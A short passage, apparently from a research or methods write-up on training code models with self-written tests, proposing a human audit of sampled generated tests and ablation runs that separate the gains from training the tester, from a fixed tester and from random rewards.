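5. An audit in which people read a random sample of the self-written tests, judge them against the task description and not only the reference solution, and check that they really exercise the function. With 200 tests, an estimate of 20% invalid has a margin of about 5.5 points either way. A second sample should come from the tests that decided which solutions won, since a rare wrong test can matter more than many trivial ones.

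Each version of the training should run at least three times. Suppose the full loop gains 6 points on the hidden suite, training with a fixed tester gains 4, and training with random rewards gains 3. Training the tester would then account for 2 of the 6 points, the information in the fixed tester's tests for 1, and training on random rewards for the other 3.
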